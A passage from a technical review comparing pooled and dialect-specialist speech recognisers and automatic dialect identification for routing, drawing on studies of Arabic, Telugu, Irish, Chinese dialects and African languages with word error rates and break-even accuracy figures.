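| Worst specialist | 73.61 (Egyptian) | 64.97 (Syrian) | 42.16 (Syrian) |

The best specialist comes close to the pooled model on Sudanese and beats it on Yemeni, but choosing by geography would not have identified that specialist. On Algerian speech, the specialists for neighbouring Morocco and Tunisia had error rates of 59.0% and 57.5%, both higher than the Saudi specialist's. For a dialect without its own specialist, the pooled model is the safer choice.

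### Who gains from pooling, and who pays

An older study of Telugu, a language of southern India, also found that pooling most helped the dialect with the least data. Yadavalli, Mirishkar and Vuppala trained recognisers from scratch on about 1,200 hours of spontaneous speech in three dialects (*Multi-Task End-to-End Model for Telugu Dialect and Speech Recognition*, 2022). They had the model predict the dialect token, either before or after the transcript.

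| System (WER in %) | Telangana | Coastal Andhra | Rayalaseema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training utterances | 84,800 | 70,800 | 65,300 |
| Specialists | 25.4 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| Pooled, no token | 27.0 | 33.6 | 21.85 |
| Pooled, token after the transcript | 26.6 | 31.75 | 21.61 |
| Pooled, token before the transcript | 26.99 | 30.83 | 20.83 |

Pooling without a token lowered the error rate by 2.4 points for Rayalaseema and 0.7 for Coastal Andhra, but raised it by 1.6 for Telangana. This order matches the ranking by amount of data, but the amounts are similar, and Rayalaseema had hundreds of hours of its own. Overlap between the dialects may explain more. Yadavalli and colleagues trained a text classifier on the transcripts and found that many sentences from the other two dialects overlapped with the Rayalaseema ones, so the other dialects' data was probably most useful for Rayalaseema.

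Coastal Andhra, the worst-served dialect, did best with the token in front, 3.5 points better than with its own specialist model, even though the model using the token named the right dialect only 78.5% of the time.

The most carefully controlled comparison used languages, which are only an analogy for dialects because they usually differ more, tend to have their own spelling, and are easier for speakers to name. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 1.6-billion-weight version of Omnilingual ASR, a model that covers more than 1,600 languages, on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, with 26 to 197 hours per language. It trained one model per language for 5,000 steps each (a step is one update of the weights), and one model on all 19 languages for the same number of steps.

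The separate models had an average WER of 31.5%, compared with 32.5% for the single model. The single model was significantly worse on 11 languages and better on two. It had been trained on each language far less often, so Olufemi and colleagues also trained it for 20,000 steps, which narrowed the gap to 0.7 points. Models for language families came within 0.6 points of the separate ones on average. Pooling the related languages Amharic and Tigrinya lowered WER slightly for both, but pooling the three Kwa languages of West Africa raised it by 1.2 points.

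The longer training had little effect on the average, but it changed which languages did worse because of pooling. The next table shows the average result for the five languages with the most data and for the five with the least. A positive number means the single model was worse than the separate ones.

| Languages | Single model, 5,000 steps | Single model, 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the most data (182 to 197 hours) | +2.4 points | 0.0 points |
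| Five with the least data (26 to 41 hours) | −0.1 points | +1.2 points |

The single model did worse than separate models on the large languages after short training, as Djanibekov and colleagues would predict, but on the small ones after longer training. Perhaps it had fitted the large languages more closely and the rest less well. Olufemi and colleagues trained each model only once and warn that differences of about a point may not appear again if the experiment is repeated. Ikposo, the language recognized least accurately, did worse with the single model under both training schedules. Its WER was 69.2% with its own model, and 72.3% and 71.4% with the single one.

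### A few hours of speech per dialect

*ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues, 2025) found that separate models for each dialect beat a single pooled model, even though every dialect had little training data. This is unexpected if pooling helps small dialects most. NADI is a yearly contest on Arabic dialects, and in 2025 it provided 1,600 training utterances for each of eight countries, or 1.6 to 2.4 hours per dialect. The team fine-tuned Whisper-medium, which has 769 million weights, once on all the data and once for each dialect. The eight dialect models had an average WER of 46.71%, against 48.21% for the single model.

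The character error rate was about 18% for both, so the specialists got more whole words right without getting more letters right, possibly because they had learned the transcribers' spelling habits and were no better at recognising the sounds. Elleuch and colleagues give no results by dialect for the single model, so it is unclear which speakers gained. They also don't report whether the two designs had the same amount of training. Almajai did control for extra training, using degraded audio from the same corpus, and found that known dialect labels improved results by 1.9 points.

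In *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) describe pooled and specialist models as comparable. They fine-tuned Whisper-small (244 million weights) on Gulf, Levantine, Iraqi, Egyptian and Maghrebi (north-west African) Arabic. They capped each dialect at 20 hours, including test data, so that none would dominate, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

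They report an average difference of 8.42% in favour of the specialists, but don't state whether this is relative or in points. In an earlier thesis on the same question, Ozyilmaz reported a difference of 5.24%, which the thesis's tables show was in points, averaged over the five dialects and MSA. The 8.42% is therefore probably in points as well. If it is relative, it still comes to about 7 points, because the error rates are around 80%. Either way, it is several times the gain that Elleuch and colleagues found, so "comparable" understates the difference.

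The thesis also gives results by dialect, from a single training run. On the five dialects alone, the specialist models lowered the error rate by 4.4 points on average, and Maghrebi accounted for more than half of the total reduction.

| Dialect | Pooled WER | Specialist WER | Matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi | 90.22% | 78.56% | 11.66 |
| Levantine | 79.06% | 73.87% | 5.19 |
| Gulf | 83.04% | 79.12% | 3.92 |
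| Iraqi | 84.91% | 83.78% | 1.13 |
| Egyptian | 73.89% | 73.71% | 0.18 |

These models were first fine-tuned on some Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Without that step, the Levantine specialist was 4.6 points worse than the pooled model instead of 5.2 points better, so a single run is weak evidence. Maghrebi speakers, for whom the pooled model was least accurate, gained the most from a specialist, but its transcripts still had nearly four errors for every five words, too many to be of much use.

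### Why the results differ

| Study | Speech per variety | Pooled WER | Specialist WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djanibekov and colleagues, Arabic | 4 to 612 hours | 32.6% | 33.2% |
| Yadavalli and colleagues, Telugu | about 400 hours | 27.5% | 28.0% |
| Olufemi and colleagues, 19 languages, 5,000 steps | 26 to 197 hours | 32.5% | 31.5% |
| Elleuch and colleagues, Arabic | 1.6 to 2.4 hours | 48.2% | 46.7% |
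| Ozyilmaz, Arabic | up to 20 hours | 82.2% | 77.8% |

The hours per dialect don't explain the pattern alone, since the specialists do better in the two studies with the least data. The other data in the pool probably matters more. The Kuwaiti specialist trained on 4 hours of Kuwaiti without the 1,500 hours of other Arabic. Each specialist in the NADI experiment went without only about 13 hours from seven other dialects, and Whisper's pretraining had already included some Arabic. A small dialect should benefit from pooling when the pool is large and includes a closely related dialect, as Saudi seems to be for Kuwaiti.

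Two of the Arabic studies suggest that specialist models help more with dialects that are further from most of the pooled data. The largest matched gain in the thesis is for Maghrebi, and the largest gain in Djanibekov and colleagues' table is for Tunisian, a Maghrebi dialect. In both cases, most of the pool came from further east. But Moroccan, also Maghrebi, gained less than a point from its specialist in Djanibekov and colleagues' test, and Egyptian gained 9 points there and almost nothing in the thesis. None of these studies separates the effect of distance from the effects of recording conditions and data size.

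The choice of base model can matter more than the choice between dialect specialists and one general model. When Elleuch and colleagues replaced Whisper-medium with a version of SeamlessM4T-v2, a larger speech and translation model, that had been adapted to Egyptian Arabic, their specialists' average WER fell from 46.7% to 39.2%, five times the improvement they got from splitting up the dialects. Djanibekov and colleagues found that the QASR-only model beat the specialists for Syrian, Moroccan, Palestinian and Kuwaiti without any fine-tuning on those dialects. A team with a fixed budget might do better to look for a stronger base model first. It is harder to tell whether specialists would still help with that stronger model, because none of these studies includes the full comparison on both a weak and a strong base.

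Equal training is also hard to define. If every model gets the same number of steps, a model pooled over five dialects sees each dialect about a fifth as often as a specialist does. Ozyilmaz used this rule in the thesis, and it may account for part of the specialists' lead. If the pooled model gets as many steps as all the specialists together, it sees each dialect equally often but gets many more weight updates than any one specialist. The 20,000-step model in WaxalNet had about a fifth of the 95,000 steps that the 19 separate models used in total. More training might shrink the remaining 0.7-point gap further, or it might increase the losses on the small languages.

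### What a known label leaves untested

All of these studies train and test mainly on speech from the same collections, so a specialist can gain by adapting to a collection's microphones, topics and transcribers as well as to the dialect. Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER?*, separated these effects for Sudanese Arabic. An adapter trained on one Sudanese collection improved Whisper's results for new speakers from that collection but brought no significant gain on a second Sudanese test set. When Hamed tested models fine-tuned on Sudanese on a different collection, merging spelling variants lowered their error rates by 10.8 to 12.7 points, compared with only 4.9 to 7.1 for unadapted models. A gain of one or two points on speech from the training collection could easily come entirely from such effects, and a user dictating a message would not notice it.

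The tests also assume that each speaker has one dialect and that it is on the list. Yadavalli and colleagues found that many city dwellers in their data used regional words with a standard accent. In *NADI 2026*, Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) point out that deployed systems serve people whose dialect isn't known in advance, so they ran one of that year's tests without country labels.

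## Tests of automatic dialect identification

In some recent tests, software identifies the dialect correctly in more than 80% of clips, but it can do far worse on recordings from a new source. In the 2026 round of the NADI contest on Arabic, the organisers' own identifier was right 81% of the time on recordings like its training data and 29% on newly collected ones. Accuracy also differs between dialects, so software with a good average can still get a particular dialect wrong most of the time.

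### How an identifier works

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Voxlect*, built identifiers for 11 groups of dialects and regional languages. Their design is typical:

1. An encoder, such as Whisper's, summarises each short slice of the audio in numbers. Each layer of the encoder produces its own version, and the identifier takes a weighted average of them.
2. A small network processes each slice separately.
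3. Pooling averages the slices over time, so that a clip of any length becomes a single list of numbers.
4. A classifier turns this list into one score per dialect.
5. A formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and the dialect with the highest probability is the guess.

The usual formula for converting scores into probabilities divides e^z(k) by the sum of e^z(j) over all dialects j, where z(k) is the score for dialect k. For three dialects with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

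Developers can leave the encoder frozen and train only a small classifier on its output. They can also fine-tune the encoder, fully or with an adapter as Feng, Huang and colleagues did, so that it preserves more of the detail that separates dialects. Or they can train a large audio model, which takes in sound and produces text, to write the name of the dialect. Such a model needs no separate classifier, but the operator has to calculate the dialect probabilities from the output token probabilities.

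### Accuracy by dialect

The three leading teams in the contest described in *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* each took a different one of these approaches. Their systems had to tell 16 Chinese dialects apart, with about seven hours of speech per dialect in the open test and ten in a hidden test. No speaker appeared in both the training and test recordings that the organisers supplied. The overall scores count each dialect equally, and the last two columns show results from the open test.

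| System | Open test | Hidden test | Shaanxi | Hakka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on frozen features from two encoders | 83.2% | 79.8% | 96.0% | 61.9% |
| Adapted speech model | 78.5% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 23.6% |
| Large audio model that generates the label | 73.4% | 69.5% | 92.5% | 44.3% |

The organisers' baseline, a recogniser that outputs a dialect label before the transcript, scored 53.6% on the open test. The ranking is weak evidence of which approach works best, because the teams also used different encoders and training data. The winner started from two encoders that already specialised in language identification and Chinese dialects.

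The Hakka results matter more for routing than the averages do. By the break-even formula, if an identifier recognises only 23.6% of Hakka speech, routing helps Hakka speakers only if the right specialist saves more than three times as many points as a wrong one adds. If the identifier recognises 61.9%, as the winner does, saving about 0.6 times as many points as a wrong one adds is enough. For Shaanxi speakers, almost any saving is enough.

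Hakka was also the hardest dialect to transcribe. The three best recognisers in the contest had an average character error rate of 31% on it, compared with 5% on Shaanxi. Across the 16 dialects, those identified more accurately also tended to have lower transcription error (a correlation of −0.76), so a router would often send the speakers who most need a better recogniser to the wrong specialist model. Wu, the dialect group around Shanghai, is an exception and a better candidate for routing, because the leading identifiers identified it correctly 88% of the time but the leading recognisers had a character error rate of 17%. Nanjing speech was harder to identify (67%), but its error rate was only 7%, so there was less to gain from a specialist.

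For Voxlect, Feng, Huang and colleagues trained dialect identifiers on more than two million clips from 30 public collections. The table shows their F1 scores with the large Whisper encoder. F1 combines the share of a dialect's clips that the identifier labels correctly with the share of clips given that label that belong to the dialect. All dialects count equally, and a perfect score is 1.

| Language group | Labels | Accuracy | F1 |
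|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3 | 98.6% | 0.98 |
| Thai | 4 | 96.3% | 0.94 |
| Arabic | 5 | 94.2% | 0.92 |
| German | 5 | 93.6% | 0.88 |
| French | 4 | 87.0% | 0.71 |
| English | 16 | 83.0% | 0.76 |
| Mandarin and Cantonese | 8 | 82.5% | 0.70 |
| Tibetan | 3 | 82.0% | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 6 | 77.8% | 0.79 |
| Languages of India | 23 | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| Italian | 3 | 73.9% | 0.75 |

F1 scores for French and Mandarin are much lower than their accuracy suggests, as happens when an identifier does well on common dialects and poorly on rare ones. Most mistakes were between neighbouring dialects. For example, the identifier confused the Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu varieties of Mandarin in 21% of cases, but seldom confused European Spanish with Latin American Spanish.

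The identifier labelled 17% of Urdu clips as Hindi and 12.5% of Hindi clips as Urdu. The two languages sound very similar in everyday speech, but people write them in different scripts, so a routing error could produce a transcript that the speaker cannot read.

Some of the high scores may come from differences in the recordings instead of the speech. In the Indian test, all the English clips came from Common Voice, a volunteer-recorded collection, while the clips in the other 22 languages came from a different collection. The identifier got 100% of the English clips right. English sounds unlike the other languages, but the identifier could also have used differences in microphones or background noise. Feng, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their identifiers across different kinds of recordings, such as training on read speech and testing on natural speech.

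### New recordings

In *NADI 2025*, Talafha, Toyin and colleagues (2025) asked teams to tell apart the dialects of eight Arab countries. The training and test recordings came from different series, which made it harder for systems to rely on familiar voices or soundtracks. The best of five teams reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for the organisers' baseline. The winning team had first trained the Whisper encoder on a much larger Arabic dialect collection.

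The second team improved its identifier from 69% to 76.4% by re-creating the training clips in the voices of four other speakers and training on both the original and re-created clips. Because several voices then say the same thing in the same dialect, the identifier is less likely to associate a dialect with one person's voice.

The 2026 test was harder. Sullivan and colleagues collected new recordings of 18 city dialects in six countries and told the teams only that the countries were among 20 possible ones. Their baseline, trained on ten hours of speech per dialect, scored 81.2% on familiar recordings but 28.7% on the new ones. The best of 12 teams reached 56.2%. Three of the top five systems analysed the words as well as the sound, and the winner gave its text-based part a weight of 30%.

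The organisers concede that the task may have been too difficult. A company usually knows roughly where its customers live, so it could shorten the list of possible dialects and probably get better results. Still, the drop is large compared with the accuracy that routing requires. In Djanibekov and colleagues' cross-tests, the break-even accuracy was 50% for Tunisian speakers and 91% for Saudi speakers. An identifier with 56% accuracy on both groups would help the Tunisian speakers slightly and harm the Saudi speakers.

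The same contest's transcription test did not provide country labels, so a dialect identifier might have been useful. Sullivan and colleagues were surprised that no team used one, although the winning team did not describe its system. The runner-up used a general Arabic recogniser without further training and came within half a point of the winner. The organisers suggest that teams may lack the data to train specialist models, and call for a direct comparison.

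### Irish

An older study of Irish shows that the benefit of identification can depend on the dialect. Irish has three main dialects, those of Ulster, Connacht and Munster, and no spoken standard. In *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained identifiers on 136 hours of speech, divided equally among the dialects. An identifier trained from scratch was right 64% of the time, while one first trained to distinguish 107 languages was right 73% of the time.

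The better identifier recognised Ulster speech about 94% of the time. Since the test set was balanced, its overall average implies only about 62% for the other two dialects, Connacht and Munster, which it mostly confused with each other.

Lonergan and colleagues then added a text model that guessed the dialect from a transcript, and combined the two sets of probabilities:

P = (1 − λ) × P(sound) + λ × P(text).

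They chose λ = 0.2 because it worked best on a separate set of recordings. If the sound model gives Connacht 48% and Munster 45%, while the text model gives them 20% and 70%, the combined probabilities are 42% and 50%, so the guess changes to Munster. Overall accuracy rose to 76%, with gains of about six points each for Connacht and Munster and a loss of about two for Ulster. The text model alone was right only 54% of the time, but it seems to have made different mistakes from the sound model. In a live system, it would have to work from a recogniser's transcript, which might contain errors or replace dialect words with standard ones.

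The same team had earlier found that Irish recognisers did worst on Ulster speech even with balanced training data. In Irish, unlike in Hakka, the worst-served speakers are the easiest to identify. Some linguists divide Irish into only two groups, Ulster and the south. A router with those two labels would avoid most of the confusion, but Lonergan and colleagues considered the available speech too scarce to split between specialist models at all.

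### When Whisper gets the language wrong

A system can misidentify some speakers' language before it even tries to identify their dialect. Unless an operator sets the language, Whisper has to detect it before transcribing, and a mistake can produce a transcript in another language. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) tested the small version of Whisper on many accents, using 1,000 clips of each. It recognised all the Midwestern American clips as English, but 91.8% of the Welsh ones, 75.2% of the Singaporean ones and 61.4% of the Malaysian ones. Among the Chinese varieties, it recognised about 91% of mainland Mandarin clips as Chinese, but 10.3% of those in Min Dong, spoken around the city of Fuzhou.

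In a small trial with hotel requests, Whisper's own language detector chose the wrong language for 59 of 595 English requests by five people in Singapore, and for 148 of 300 Mandarin requests by ten people in south-eastern China. It identified one man's English as Malay or Indonesian.

To fix this, they trained a small classifier on the output of Whisper's frozen encoder and passed its prediction to the decoder. The next table gives results for English, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Hindi speech.

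| Recogniser | Language detector | Detection accuracy | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | its own | 71.5% | 139.4% |
| Whisper-small | new classifier | 97.2% | 31.7% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | its own | 80.3% | 40.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | new classifier | 98.1% | 28.6% |

The comparison favours the new classifier because it chose among five languages, while Whisper chose among nearly a hundred, and because it had trained on the accents in the test. With Whisper-large-v3, an ordinary small network using the same features did almost as well as the new method, reaching 96.1% accuracy and a WER of 29.3%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the shorter list of languages and the accented training data. A service that handles only English could avoid the problem by setting the language to English in advance.

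Still, the results show that an automatic front end can add to inequality between speakers, though the per-accent figures are for Whisper-small and the larger model may have smaller gaps. A replacement can also be biased. When trained on only 500 clips per language, the ordinary network on Whisper-small recognised every Hindi-accented English clip but none of the 184 Chinese clips from Hong Kong.

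### What the labels stand for

Accuracy scores depend on each clip having one correct label, which is often doubtful. Talafha and colleagues labelled Arabic speech by country to get reasonably diverse coverage, but they admit that these labels may be problematic because Arabic dialects form a continuum that doesn't follow borders. A router that relies on such labels may treat two cities in one country as having the same dialect and two villages on either side of a border as having different ones. Labels can also overlap. ChinaVoices has separate labels for Minnan and Chaoshan, though linguists usually class Chaoshan speech as a branch of Minnan. The leading identifiers labelled 20% of its Minnan clips as Chaoshan.

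The available data often determines the dialect categories. Voxlect gives the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia its own label because the source collection has so many recordings from there. It groups French speakers from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany under one label because the data includes so few of them. Feng, Huang and colleagues left out speakers from Colombia, where two of their Spanish categories overlap, but a real service can't exclude such speakers. Many Voxlect labels also come from speakers' own reports, and people may judge their own dialect differently.

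Researchers at Meta found that geography and self-identified ethnicity were poor indicators of accent, so they grouped ten-second clips of speech by sound, without human labels, and used the groups to train a single English recogniser. Word error rates fell by about 10% in relative terms, and the gains were largest across accents. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of grouping.

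Speakers may also use a local dialect with family and something closer to the standard with a machine, or switch between them within a sentence. Because pooling averages a whole clip, a sentence that is half Egyptian and half Modern Standard Arabic gets one set of probabilities that fits neither half. Other sentences fit several dialects equally well. The 2024 NADI contest, which used written text, allowed more than one correct dialect per sentence, but the two speech contests required a single answer.

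### Confidence and unlisted dialects

A router can fall back on the pooled model when the identifier's confidence is low, but only if that confidence is reliable. The NADI contests measure this partly by average cost, which counts missed dialects and false alarms. Talafha and colleagues explain that when two identifiers are about equally accurate, the one with the lower cost tends to put a wider margin between the right dialect and the others. In 2026, the most accurate system had a cost of 11.3, while the runner-up was 1.5 points less accurate but had a cost of 8.6. The runner-up might therefore suit a router with a fallback better.

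A low cost score doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities, however. Suppose an identifier reports 90% confidence on a set of new recordings but is right on only 56% of them. An operator who requires 80% confidence would send all of them to specialist models, and 44% would go to the wrong one. To detect this, the operator needs labelled recordings from the service itself, since probabilities that were accurate on the training collection may be inaccurate elsewhere.

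Speakers of unlisted dialects pose a similar problem. An identifier's probabilities always add up to 100% across its listed dialects, so one with no Algerian label may confidently classify an Algerian speaker as Moroccan. In Djanibekov and colleagues' tests, the pooled model did better on Algerian speech than any specialist. An "other" label, which Voxlect has for English and German, allows speech to be classified as outside the listed dialects, but the label's training examples can't cover every dialect that speakers will use.

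### The delay in live transcription

An identifier also needs enough speech. Feng, Huang and colleagues excluded clips shorter than three seconds as too short to identify reliably, so their results don't cover short commands such as "turn on the lights". Among the remaining clips, those longer than six seconds had a higher F1 with the Whisper encoder than shorter ones for Tibetan (0.83 against 0.70) and Thai (0.97 against 0.92), but there was almost no difference for Mandarin or Spanish.

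A three-second wait is fine for a recorded interview but a problem for live captions or a voice assistant. Feng, Tan and Pilanci aim for a response within half a second, to keep the timing of a conversation natural. Their classifier adds little computing time because it reuses the output of Whisper's encoder, but even a fast classifier has to wait for the person to speak. Meta's researchers avoided the delay, and a privacy problem, by assigning every recording to an "unknown" group instead of analysing the speaker when the recogniser is in use.

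A live service could instead start with the pooled model and switch once the identifier's confidence is high enough, though words already on the screen might change. It could also store the dialect identified in a user's earlier recordings. That would remove the wait for returning users, but on a shared device it could send one family member's speech to a specialist model chosen for another.

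## Experiments where software guesses the dialect and routes

In 2026, Almajai measured how well routing works when software guesses the dialect. A pooled model's WER averaged 56.6% across eight Arabic dialects. Sending each utterance to the specialist for the guessed dialect lowered the average to 55.7%, and using the true dialect lowered it to 54.7%. Speakers of Jordanian Arabic did worse with guessed labels than with no routing. Such measurements are rare, and two earlier teams built the whole pipeline without making one.

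### Two early systems

*DYN-ASR* (Manepalli, Whitenack and Nemecek, 2021) describes a pipeline for ticket machines and information kiosks in places such as airports. One program identifies the language (English, Mandarin or Tamil), a second identifies the accent, and the device then runs a recogniser fine-tuned for that accent. The pipeline was meant to spare travellers from choosing a language on a touchscreen and to fit several languages on a small device. A version for English and Mandarin used 775 MB of memory, while two ordinary speech servers for the same languages needed about 3,500 MB.

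The language identifier was right 85% of the time, and the accent identifier was right 74% of the time on eight English accents. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, about 63% of English recordings would reach the right recogniser. But Manepalli and colleagues used the annotated accent to choose the recogniser when they measured word error rates. With known labels, the special**recognisers** beat a publicly available model trained on several accents by 0.1 points on Indian English, 1.4 on Chinese English and 2.0 on Malaysian English. At 63% accuracy, Indian speakers would lose their gain if the wrong recogniser were just 0.2 points worse than the multi-accent model. Some recordings would go to a recogniser for another language, which would raise the error rate far more.

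Waheed, Talafha and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Dialect-Aware Arabic Speech Recognition System*, put a similar pipeline for Arabic on a public web page. Visitors recorded or uploaded speech, then either chose a dialect or let an identifier choose among 17 dialects and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The page showed the identifier's five best guesses with its confidence in each. Only Egyptian, Moroccan and MSA had their own recognisers, so speech with any of the other 15 labels went to general-purpose models.

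The evidence consists of sample transcripts. For one Egyptian sentence, the Egyptian specialist matched the reference word for word, while the Moroccan specialist and unadapted Whisper both made mistakes. Waheed and colleagues give no error rates with or without routing, so the samples show that a specialist can help, but not how often the pipeline improves transcripts.

### Eight Arabic dialects with the labels hidden

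Almajai used recordings from the 2026 NADI contest. One of the contest's tests covered Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Mauritania, Morocco, Palestine, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The organisers had degraded the audio to imitate a very poor connection, removing almost everything above 2 kHz, which is one reason the error rates are so high. Every recording was labelled with its country, so Almajai could route first by the true label and then by a guess made without it.

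Almajai made each specialist by training the pooled adapter further on one country's recordings, for 300 update steps in four cases and 100 in the others. Since extra training might help regardless of the data, Almajai also trained the pooled adapter for the same number of extra steps on all eight dialects together. That changed the average WER by 0.0 points, while the specialists reduced it by 1.9. The gain therefore came from specialising, which most of the known-label studies could not show because they lacked this control.

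The Mauritanian specialist's apparent gain, however, fell from 6.3 points to 2.8 once both models had a cap on runaway outputs. The Yemeni gain fell from 3.9 points to 2.0. About half of the apparent gain for these two dialects therefore came from removing repetitive text, which the cap does without any training. The rest of Almajai's routing results include the cap.

Almajai used a linear probe, a very simple classifier on top of Whisper's frozen encoder, to guess the dialect. Trained on the 12,800 training utterances, the probe was right on 65.3% of 10,808 held-out ones, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It most often confused Algeria with Morocco, followed by Egypt with Jordan and Jordan with the Emirates. About a fifth of the held-out utterances seemed to share a source with training recordings, but the probe did slightly worse on those, so familiar voices do not explain its accuracy.

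| System | Dialect-average WER | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled adapter | 56.56% | 0% |
| All eight specialists merged into one | 56.31% | 13% |
| Specialists, guessed dialect | 55.73% | 44% |
| Specialists, true dialect | 54.66% | 100% |

Merging the eight adapters by averaging the changes they make to the model's weights would make a dialect identifier unnecessary. But it loses most of the adapters' benefit, because the other seven adapters' changes tend to raise the error rate on any given dialect.

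The routing gain of 0.8 points held up when Almajai repeatedly resampled the utterances, so it is statistically reliable for these recordings and these trained models. Retraining the models could still change it. When Almajai retrained the Mauritanian specialist from a different random start, the model's WER changed by 0.4 points.

The break-even formula predicts the average result well. The right specialist lowers the error rate by 1.9 points on average and a wrong one raises it by 1.4, so routing must be about 42% accurate to break even. At the probe's accuracy of 65.3%, the formula predicts a reduction of about 0.8 points, which is what Almajai observed. The match is partly luck, because the formula ignores two effects that roughly cancel out. The probe tends to confuse dialects whose specialists do less harm than average, and a calculation that allows for this predicts that routing will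 recover 51% of the possible gain. The actual figure was 44%, because the probe's mistakes fell more often on utterances that were hard to transcribe.

Almajai concludes that further effort should go into the identifier. Tuning the probe raised its accuracy to 69.5%, but the share of the gain recovered rose only from 44% to 47%, which lowered WER by about 0.06 points. The formula predicts more than twice that improvement, so the extra correct guesses seem to have been on utterances where the choice of specialist mattered little. Even a perfect identifier could lower WER by at most 1.9 points with these specialists.

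### Break-even accuracy for each dialect

Almajai also ran every specialist on every dialect, so a threshold can be calculated for each dialect. In the next table, the mismatch cost is the plain average over the seven wrong specialists. The dialects are ordered by their error rates in the contest, where Almajai's entry used true labels.

| Dialect | Contest WER | Matched gain | Mismatch cost | Accuracy needed |
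|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritanian | 77% | 2.8 | 0.51 | 15% |
| Algerian | 72% | 3.1 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Yemeni | 63% | 2.0 | 1.11 | 36% |
| Moroccan | 60% | 2.2 | 2.14 | 49% |
| Egyptian | 58% | 1.8 | 1.51 | 46% |
| Jordanian | 44% | 0.6 | 1.93 | 76% |
| Emirati | 44% | 1.6 | 1.47 | 48% |
| Palestinian | 39% | 1.1 | 1.71 | 61% |

The probe recognised 57.5% of Jordanian utterances, its lowest accuracy on any dialect and well below the 76% needed. The formula predicts that routing will raise the Jordanian WER by 0.5 points, and the measured rise was 0.8 points, from 48.7% to 49.5%. The effect of a wrong guess depends on which specialist it selects. The Palestinian specialist would lower Jordanian speakers' WER by 0.3 points, but the probe mostly confused them with Egyptians and Emiratis, whose specialists raise it by 2.3 and 1.4 points.

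Mauritanian speakers benefit from routing once the probe's accuracy exceeds about 15%. Since the probe was right at least 57.5% of the time on every dialect, they should gain at least 1.4 points on average if the formula holds. Palestinian and Moroccan speakers are closer to the break-even point, even though the Moroccan threshold looks comfortable. The Algerian specialist raises Moroccan speakers' WER by 4.0 points, the largest increase for any pairing, and the probe confused these two dialects most often. If every mistake on Moroccan speech led to the Algerian specialist, the threshold would rise from 49% to 65%.

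These results are fairly encouraging for equity. The two worst-served dialects, Mauritanian and Algerian, gain the most from their own specialists and, unexpectedly, lose the least from the wrong ones. Perhaps the pooled model's transcripts of these dialects are already so poor that a wrong specialist can't make them much worse. Routing by guess should therefore lower the highest error rate and narrow the gap between dialects. It does make one group worse off, but that group is one of the better-served ones. The Chinese contest results suggest a less favourable pattern, since the dialects that were hard to identify in the *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* also tended to have the most transcription errors.

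The practical benefit is doubtful all the same, since even the Mauritanian specialist had a WER of 73.3%.

Protecting Jordanian speakers is hard when software guesses the dialect. If the operator removed the Jordanian specialist, speakers whom the probe recognises would lose their small gain, and those it sends to the Egyptian or Emirati specialist would be no better off. The operator would instead have to require more confidence in the guess before using those other specialists. Almajai's router always followed the best guess, so the effect of this rule is unknown.

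Almajai trained and tested the probe on the same collection, so it may also be less accurate on new recordings. If its accuracy fell to 29%, which the NADI organisers' identifier reached on new recordings, Almajai's specialists would raise the average WER by about 0.4 points. At the best team's 56%, they would lower it by about 0.5 points. These are rough estimates because the NADI identification test had different dialects and more possible labels.

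### Cheaper and larger improvements

Other changes to the same pooled model had effects of similar size.

| Change | Points saved |
|---|---|
| Cap on runaway outputs | 1.0 |
| Beam search, in addition to the cap | 1.3 |
| Routing by guessed dialect, in addition to the cap | 0.8 |
| Routing by true dialect, in addition to the cap | 1.9 |

Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts as the model decodes, instead of always taking the most likely next piece. Decoding took about 2.3 times as long with beam search on the one dialect Almajai timed. The pooled model with beam search reached 55.3%, slightly better than the routed specialists without it. A team can combine beam search with routing. With beam search on, routing by the true labels still improved the result by 1.8 points, and routing by the probe recovered 41% of that gain.

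Using a better base model lowered WER about twice as much as perfect dialect labels did, though the comparison is loose because the routing experiment used different recordings. On the contest's mixed-dialect test, Almajai replaced Whisper large-v3-turbo, which has a shortened decoder, with the full large-v3. After fine-tuning, the full model's WER was 3.76 points lower, or 2.65 points lower when both models had adapters of the same size.

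The ranking in the eight-country test also suggests that routing was not the main factor. Almajai's entry used the true country labels to choose specialist models for four countries and the full Whisper model for the other four, yet it came seventh of nine, with a WER of 57.1% (57.2% in the organisers' table). Sullivan and colleagues list the systems and how each used the country label.

| Place and team | Dialect-average WER | Reported use of the label |
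|---|---|---|
| 1. Wifaq | 43.2% | none |
| 2. Resonate | 50.3% | one model receives the label |
| 3. Thakaa | 50.4% | three dialects have their own groups of recognisers |
| 4. KAND CA | 51.1% | a separate spelling corrector for each dialect |
| 6. Nile | 56.9% | none |
| 7. Itgan (Almajai) | 57.2% | specialists, and a choice of base model |
| 8. Sabaa | 59.8% | a separate adapter for each dialect |
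| Unadapted Whisper large-v3 | 81.4% | none |

The fifth and ninth teams did not describe their systems. Wifaq, the winner, trained four recognisers on different mixtures of data and combined their outputs by voting on each word. It also trained a language model, which scores how plausible a sequence of words is, on speech transcripts and about 440,000 tweets in dialect. Its extra recordings included speech from Casablanca, the collection that supplied the test audio. That probably helped, but it can't explain the whole lead, since KAND CA used Casablanca too and finished eight points behind.

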